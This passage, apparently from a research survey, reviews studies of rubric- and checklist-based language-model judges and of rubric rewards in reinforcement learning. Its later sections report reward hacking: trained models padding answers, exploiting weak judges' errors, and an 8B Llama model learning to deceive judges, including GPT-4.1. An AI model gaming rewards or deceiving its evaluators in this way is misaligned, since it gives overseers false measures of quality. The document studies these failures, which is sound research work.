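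The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge the problem, state which queries it supports, and implement those, so the second answer wins. The model's rubric requires the answer to cover all cases and to use a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned, which makes the first answer win. Applying the model's rubric correctly would still reward the false claim, and reasoning longer about whether the code uses the right library wouldn't change that.

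Another case is more debatable. A user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate rather than calculate with a guess. The model's rubric rewards a calculation that assumes 3 percent. The label favours the answer that asks, but many people would rather have an estimate with the assumption clearly stated. The annotators' criterion against guessing is easy to check, but they included it based on a judgment about what this user needed.

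### Mistakes that remain with the human rubric

Even with rubrics written by humans, the judges chose the worse answer in at least 15 percent of cases. The researchers blame most of these errors on how the judges applied the criteria, and give four examples.

In one case, the user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one answer supplied only part of the function but chose it anyway because its diagnosis of the problem was better. This is clearly the judge's mistake, because it found the failure and ignored it.

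The next two examples are less clear. One prompt called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge decided that both answers failed the NFL requirement and picked the one that met four of the five criteria. The researchers count this as an error because the judge prioritized the criteria wrongly, but the criteria had no weights, and most checklists work by counting the criteria an answer meets. In the other example, two answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge needed another basis for choosing between them and added a criterion of its own.

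The fourth example is the SQL request again. The judge chose code that compiled but had only comments in place of the conversion, rejecting code that attempted the conversion but didn't compile. The researchers treat this choice as wrong. If these are the same two answers as before, which isn't clear, the paper's two examples are inconsistent about which answer should win.

### When generated checklists helped

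Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist for every prompt, or only for those on which its verdicts are inconsistent. Their judges first compared each pair of answers ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. A judge then used a checklist only if the less popular answer had received a minimum number of votes, which the researchers varied from one to five. With a minimum of three, for example, a 7 to 3 split led to a checklist, but an 8 to 2 split did not.

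This selective use helped only some judges, with no obvious pattern by size. In pairwise comparisons, the differences were significant with all six kinds of checklist for GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but with none of them for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Small judges gained only slightly from checklists in these comparisons, although they might be expected to need the most help.

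GPT-4o wrote all six kinds of checklist, each with different instructions. One prompt was a plain baseline, and another was TICK's. The other four asked for half as many questions as the baseline, for 50% more, for questions that took likely answers into account, or for a revision after the model had criticised its first attempt. None was best overall. Self-revision produced the best checklists for two of the smaller judges in pairwise comparisons, but the worst for GPT-4o.

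GPT-4o did best with the checklists that took likely answers into account, both when comparing pairs and when scoring single answers. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the plain prompt produced a question about whether the response applies the power rule correctly. When likely answers were taken into account, the question was instead whether the response arrives at 4x + 5. The judge can answer the second question by matching the response against 4x + 5, but only because the checklist's author has already solved the problem.

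A checklist can also add requirements that the task doesn't have. In one example, the task is to identify the programming language of two lines of code. People gave the response 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist, but it gave a lower score with one. The checklist's questions were whether the response identifies the "printf" function as characteristic of C, and whether it recognises the syntax as typical of C-like languages. A response that said only "C" would be correct but fail both.

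Unhelpful questions even matched human-written criteria more often than helpful ones did. The researchers took questions for InFoBench that had strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B's scores and compared them with the criteria InFoBench's experts wrote. Of the 102 questions that moved the scores away from people's ratings, 75 matched a human-written criterion, compared with 29 of the 56 that moved them closer. The 56 come from very few checklists, so the difference may not be reliable, but resembling a human criterion clearly didn't make a question useful.

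Possible reasons include inconsistent human ratings and a 7-billion-parameter judge misapplying good questions. Whatever the reason, the finding complicates RubricBench's criterion-by-criterion comparison, which treats matching the human rubric as a measure of quality. It doesn't undermine RubricBench's main result, because that experiment directly measured whether the human rubrics led judges to the preferred answer. The human criteria in InFoBench also restate what the instruction explicitly asks for, while those in RubricBench include requirements the user didn't state.

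### Learning criteria from preferred and rejected answers

If models can't guess from the prompt alone what people care about, they may be able to infer it from people's choices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this to build *OpenRubrics*, a large collection of prompts with generated rubrics. They gave GPT-4.1 mini each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model listed the explicit requirements as "hard rules", then noted what made the preferred answer better and turned those observations into general "principles". A judge model applied the rubric to the same pair, and the researchers discarded any rubric that led the judge to choose the rejected answer.

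They then trained two copies of the small Qwen3-8B model on the results, one to write rubrics from the prompt alone and one to judge with them. The table compares this system with untrained Qwen3-8B, which wrote and applied its own rubrics, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged either with no rubric or with one from GPT-4.1 mini:

| Test set | Gemini, no rubric | Gemini, with rubric | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
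|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.6 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 71.2 | 79.2 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| InFoBench | 72.9 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 63.4 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 70.3 | 71.4 | 60.8 | 67.0 |
| Average of all ten test sets | 64.9 | 71.3 | 57.7 | 70.1 |

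Training raised Qwen's average by 12.4 points. Liu and colleagues credit the contrast between answers and the filtering of rubrics, but they didn't test either separately from the training. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also produced the training data, and together they averaged 71.3 with a rubric and no special training, so Qwen may mostly have learned to imitate them. In Zhou and Tan's small comparison, contrastive checklists did slightly worse than direct ones, which is another reason to doubt that the contrast caused the gain.

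The first two columns show that a generated rubric helps an untrained judge most when one answer breaks a definite requirement, adding 29 points on precise instructions and 9 on InFoBench. It added only about 1 point on HelpSteer3, a set of general preference judgments, and lowered the judge's score by 10 points on ordinary chat.

In a typical success from the paper, the task is to write a vivid character description in "fewer than two paragraphs". Two other trained judges chose the longer answer for its detail, although it broke the limit. The OpenRubrics judge, which had the limit as a hard rule, chose the shorter one.

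Insisting on general principles excludes useful specifics. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini rule out any criterion that mentions a specific fact or topic, so a rubric for the user with a headache and a stiff neck couldn't include a warning about meningitis. It could only include something general like "addresses serious risks".

Keeping only rubrics that reproduce the label is also somewhat circular. If people chose an answer because it was longer, a rubric that rewards thoroughness will pass the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the data, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive criteria.

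### Splitting broad criteria and removing duplicates

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that generated criteria are often too broad to separate good answers. In their method, a model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then writes criteria. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the condolence letter, "mentions the father" might become "mentions something he did" and "mentions what he meant to the colleague".

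Two filters then remove criteria that largely repeat others and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejections. On average, it expanded about 7 criteria to about 20.

More criteria help only if they don't all measure the same thing. Let μ_k be how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better answer, w_k its weight, and V the variance of the weighted sum of the criteria's errors. If every μ_k is positive and the errors are well behaved, Shen and colleagues show that

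P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × (Σ_k w_k μ_k)² / V)

Suppose m criteria have equal weights, the same μ, the same error variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The fraction in the exponent becomes

m μ² / (σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

If the errors are independent, 20 criteria provide 20 times as much evidence as one. If the errors are correlated with ρ = 0.3, 20 criteria provide only about 3 times as much (20/6.7). Seven criteria already provide 2.5 times as much, so the other 13 add little.

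The researchers therefore give overlapping criteria less weight. They estimate the correlations between criteria from unlabelled answers and set the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) × 1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a column of ones. For example, if three criteria are equally noisy, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The two overlapping criteria together then count for about 1.5 times as much as the third, rather than twice as much as they would with equal weights.

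They tested the method on 350 JudgeBench pairs, which have right answers, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs with people's votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Prompt only | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
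| Full method, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Full method, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria from the prompt alone made both judges much worse, whereas in RubricBench every judge improved with its own rubric. RubricBench's starting scores were unusually low because of how the researchers selected the pairs, which left more room to improve. Ties may also contribute to the difference. Under the paper's scoring rule, one answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and two answers will often tie on generic criteria that both meet. The paper doesn't explain how it handled ties, but if they count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50 percent even when the criteria don't favour the wrong answer.

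GPT-4o's gain of 17.7 points on JudgeBench depends heavily on Gemini's sample answers. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the full method reached only 62.3 percent. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro solves more of the problems, so its answers show GPT-4o what the right solution looks like. The criteria would then work partly as a reference answer, much like the question about 4x + 5.

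The PPE results are better evidence about preferences, and the sample is large enough to take differences of a few points seriously. Sample answers alone didn't help, but the full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.6 points and Llama's by 4.0 compared with no criteria. For GPT-4o, 2.5 of those points came from adjusting the weights. So splitting and filtering can improve generated criteria even when there is no right answer to copy, although the gain is modest.

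Shen and colleagues try to filter out criteria that point the wrong way by discarding any that favour answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 over GPT-4o's. This relies on the stronger model's answers being better, which is usually a sensible assumption, but it would also remove a valid criterion on which the small model happens to do better. For example, if small models write plainer condolence letters and grieving people prefer plain ones, the filter would discard a criterion that rewards plainness. RubricBench would be a good test for this problem because it includes many pairs in which the less polished answer is the better one. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their method on it, so their results don't show how much of the 22-to-28-point gap either method would close.

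## Do rubrics work as training rewards?

Training a model on a rubric that omits the deciding requirement may teach the model to neglect that requirement. Training also tests a rubric in a way a benchmark doesn't, because the model's answers change in response to the grades.

A rubric reward is a training reward computed from a judge's verdicts on a rubric's criteria. Reward hacking happens when the trained model's reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a source of "nearly-verifiable criteria" and treats training on them as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning. The first results, from 2025, mostly supported that view, but several 2026 studies found that rewards rose while the answers got worse.

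### The training loop

Most of these studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats five steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge grades each answer against the prompt's rubric.
3. A formula turns the verdicts on answer i into one reward, r_i.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
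5. An update makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely.

Suppose a model writes four condolence letters that pass one, two, two and three of the four checklist questions. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, so A_i is −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The model becomes more likely to write letters like the last one and less likely to write letters like the first. Every word in a letter gets the same A_i, so the update doesn't single out the sentence that made the letter pass an extra question.

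When a model is trained by comparing several answers to the same prompt, it learns nothing if they all get the same reward. If each of G answers has a chance p of passing, a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight answers, that is 43 percent. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to argue for graded rewards in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model to rewrite search queries, with a reward that combined four expert-derived criteria and a computed measure of the search results. Rewards differed between answers to the same prompt in 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent for a pass/fail reward. This increase can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because the computed measure was graded too. *Rubric-Grounded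 Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument for weighted criteria, which give partial credit for an answer that is only partly right.

### Two rewards from one rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit form, a judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted pass rate. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for each one it avoids. An answer that says very little can therefore collect some of these points, as the blank page did on the warfarin criterion.

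In the implicit form, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, as in WildBench. The researchers then rescale this score to between 0 and 1.

The two training sets, one in medicine and one in science, have about 20,000 prompts each. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer gives about 150 milliequivalents, and one of the essential criteria is that the response recommend that amount. Questions like this are hard to grade with a simple program, but they aren't subjective.

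The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared the rubric rewards with a plain 1-to-10 rating, a 1-to-10 rating by a judge that could see the reference answer, and the same short list of generic criteria for every prompt. The implicit rubric reward did best overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

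A separate experiment helps show where the gain came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used for its 1-to-10 score | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
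| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, so much of the benefit can come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. A rubric without a reference answer added 8.1 points, so rubrics also helped on their own. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones, even though the test used physicians' rubrics. Human rubrics had a large advantage in RubricBench, but there the models wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone and the pairs were unusually hard.

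The implicit form trained the better model, although the explicit form is easier to check. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The weights did little good in another test, where removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because models have difficulty predicting which mistakes to penalise.

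GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers. If the model learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores too highly, the reward and the HealthBench score would both rise. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have an answer key, and the gain on it was much smaller.

### Checklist feedback and rubric anchors

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested checklists on a wider range of requests. A large Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users, using answers of varying quality as input. A judge scored each answer 25 times on each criterion, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. For criteria simple enough to check with code, such as whether the answer contains the letter R three times, they also included a program's result in the average.

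The method doesn't use GRPO. The model writes two answers to each prompt, the higher checklist score decides which is better, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. They made the same kind of pairs with two reward models, which learn from preference data to score an answer directly, and with the same judge without a checklist:

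| What chose the better answer | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist with judge and code | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

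The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, and the last two are win rates on more general requests. Checklist feedback led on the first three, but Skywork did better on the last two, by more than 8 points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too strong, but checklist feedback was the only method that didn't make the model worse on any of the five.

The comparison between the same judge with and without a checklist is better evidence for checklists, which led by between 3.6 and 8.0 points. Code accounts for only part of that lead. Without code, the FollowBench score was 73.8, which was 3.5 points higher than with the judge that had no checklist. The checklist judge also did more work, because it gave 25 scores for each criterion instead of 25 for the whole answer. Grading everything took about four days on eight high-end processors.

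One case shows why the checklist helped. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the model produced one correct translation and one garbled mixture of languages. The judge without a checklist scored both 100. A program that checked whether the text was in Spanish also passed both, but the judge with the checklist scored the garbled one 0.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to more subjective qualities. One of their rubrics rewards a plain narrative style, with criteria for understated emotion and a voice that doesn't preach. Using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training prompts, they raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The trained model gained 4.1 and 4.5 points on two writing benchmarks and lost 1.9 on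 IFEval.

The rubric-trained model's largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing, not how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points and the lead over DeepSeek-V3 falls from 2.4 points to 1.5. The main comparison is with the same model before training, so it can't show that rubrics trained the model better than a holistic rating would have.

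Both projects ran into reward hacking. In early tests of checklist feedback, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response to the request. Huang and colleagues examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a rubric to penalise them. An answer that fails such a rubric can lose its reward from every other criterion. They report that this allowed longer training, although such a rubric only covers tricks that somebody has noticed.

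### Judge errors and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of hacking. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. The paper comes from Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Gunjal worked on both.

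In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

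The exploitation rate measures judge errors. It is the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving to 0.316. The gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* could therefore be real, since even training with the weak judge raised HealthBench scores, but the weak judge's own scores don't show when the improvement stops.

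The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Both sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answers didn't make, or accepted answers that covered the right topic but missed the exact point. Both graded all the criteria in one call, which probably added to the errors. Peng and colleagues found that judges of agent outputs also accepted partly met criteria.

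Most developers can't afford to run a panel of three expensive models throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to check whether a model is still improving. The model being trained writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the model what rubrics require, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, the model has probably stopped improving. Within each of the four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's rewards (correlation 0.91 to 0.97).

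The second cause of hacking is harder to fix. The panel preferred the answers of the model trained on medical prompts with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

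This is partly because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 percent to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a model can earn points by adding material and lose few for adding something false.

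This is Sadler's objection in a more serious form. Leaving conciseness out of a teacher's rubric may give an essay the wrong mark, but leaving it out of a training rubric leads the model to write at length. However, the holistic verdicts came from language models, not people, the link between the rubrics' content and the longer answers is a correlation, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. Judge models often favour longer answers, though, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the original model's shorter ones.

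Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model on expert-written criteria for following instructions, and its answers became a third shorter. The number meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. When they regenerated the answers and had another judge grade them, the result was in the same direction but inconclusive.

This is also why testing on rubrics like those used in training is partly circular. If neither set of rubrics penalises padding, the test score can rise while the answers become more padded. An answer key or a program can avoid the judge's errors, but only for qualities it can measure. For other qualities, the best check would be to have people compare answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric.

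### Changing the rubric or the sum

One response is to revise the rubric while the model trains. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of criteria for basic requirements such as correctness and has a language model revise the rest. The instructions for that language model mention a criterion for wit that the model being trained could exploit with sarcasm. The revising model is supposed to make only small changes while training goes well, since large ones could destabilise training. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw in developers, but here the criteria also change the answers.

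Other researchers keep the criteria and change how they use them. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and focuses more of the training on the model's weak abilities. It reports gains over the starting model of up to 7.43 points on science questions.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the usual weights with a model from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality θ meets criterion j is

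P(z_j = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ − b_j)))

where b_j is how difficult the criterion is and a_j is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Meeting a criterion then counts for more if it is a good sign of overall quality, whether or not anyone considers it important.

This should give clearer differences between answers, but it assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality. A warning about meningitis could be the most important item in a rubric and still correlate weakly with the other criteria. Under this model, it would have a low a_j and count for little.

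### Accurate judges and useful judges

If a model improves in training, that doesn't prove its judge was accurate. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high is inaccurate but harmless. Random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts.

An accurate judge can still give a poor training reward. Suppose a rubric asks whether a letter includes a specific memory of the father, and the judge's only mistake is to accept "he was a kind man" as one. If 1 letter in 20 relies on that phrase, the judge is right 95 percent of the time. But the phrase is easier to write than a real memory, so training may teach the model to use it instead in every letter, and the same judge would then be wrong almost every time.

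Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured both the accuracy of judges and the performance of models trained with them. They trained two small Qwen models on the data from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change in the judging method. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

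The first change replaced yes/no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B. Yet ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in every setting tested. Ratings probably helped training because they produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. ResearchRubrics favoured yes/no verdicts because graders agreed on them more, so the best format for measuring quality may not be the best one for training.

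The more accurate grading method sometimes also trained the better model. Grading all the criteria in one call was less accurate than grading them in separate calls in 7 of 8 settings, and separate calls trained the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons.

The researchers also varied whether and when the judge explained its verdict. Explaining before the verdict was best in only 3 of the 16 comparisons, while explaining after it was best or tied for best in 12. The second result is strange because an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. The two methods that give the verdict first differ only in whether the prompt asks for an explanation afterwards, so either the wording of the prompt matters or many of the differences are noise. Several are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

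Comparing explaining first with giving no explanation is more informative about reasoning. Explaining first did better in 7 cases, giving no explanation did better in 8, and they tied in 1. With explicit criteria, then, writing an explanation before the verdict had no clear benefit for training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model in any case and Qwen2.5-3B may be too weak to write useful explanations.

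All the test scores come from rubrics and a model grader, and two of the four test sets are held-out parts of the training data. In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues report that their judge beat others of its size by 6.8 percent and that models trained with it gained 2.9 percent on average. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much of the judge's advantage carried over to the trained models.

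### Reasoning judges in training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train with. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained other models with the smaller judges and had the reference judge grade the results. This setup shows whether a model has improved by the reference judge's standards or has only learned to get high scores from the smaller judge, but it can't show whether the reference judge is right.

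Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking the reward, and using a larger judge only delayed this. Most models reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge fell.

The researchers then had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave these rubrics to a non-reasoning Qwen3-14B judge. Agreement with the reference judge (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3-14B and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned version. The rubrics helped the judge grade ordinary answers, but models trained with the fine-tuned judge and these rubrics still hacked the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

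Reasoning judges gave a different result. Models trained with them earned high scores from the reference judge too, even when the reasoning judge agreed with it less than the non-reasoning judge with rubrics did:

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
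| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to get high scores by deceiving judges rather than by writing good answers. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6 percent there in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, but the deception still worked.

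More reasoning effort raised both agreement and the trained models' scores. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. But judges that had learned to reason without seeing the reference judge's reasoning still led to hacking, much as the non-reasoning judges did. Perhaps the successful judges had copied the reference judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool one could fool the other.

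Liu and colleagues gave rubrics only to the non-reasoning judge, so their experiment, like the RewardBench experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, didn't test a judge that had rubrics and also reasoned. Such a judge might notice when an answer contains claims about its own quality but doesn't meet the user's request. Testing this would take one more training run, with a judge that does both, and people to read what the trained model writes.
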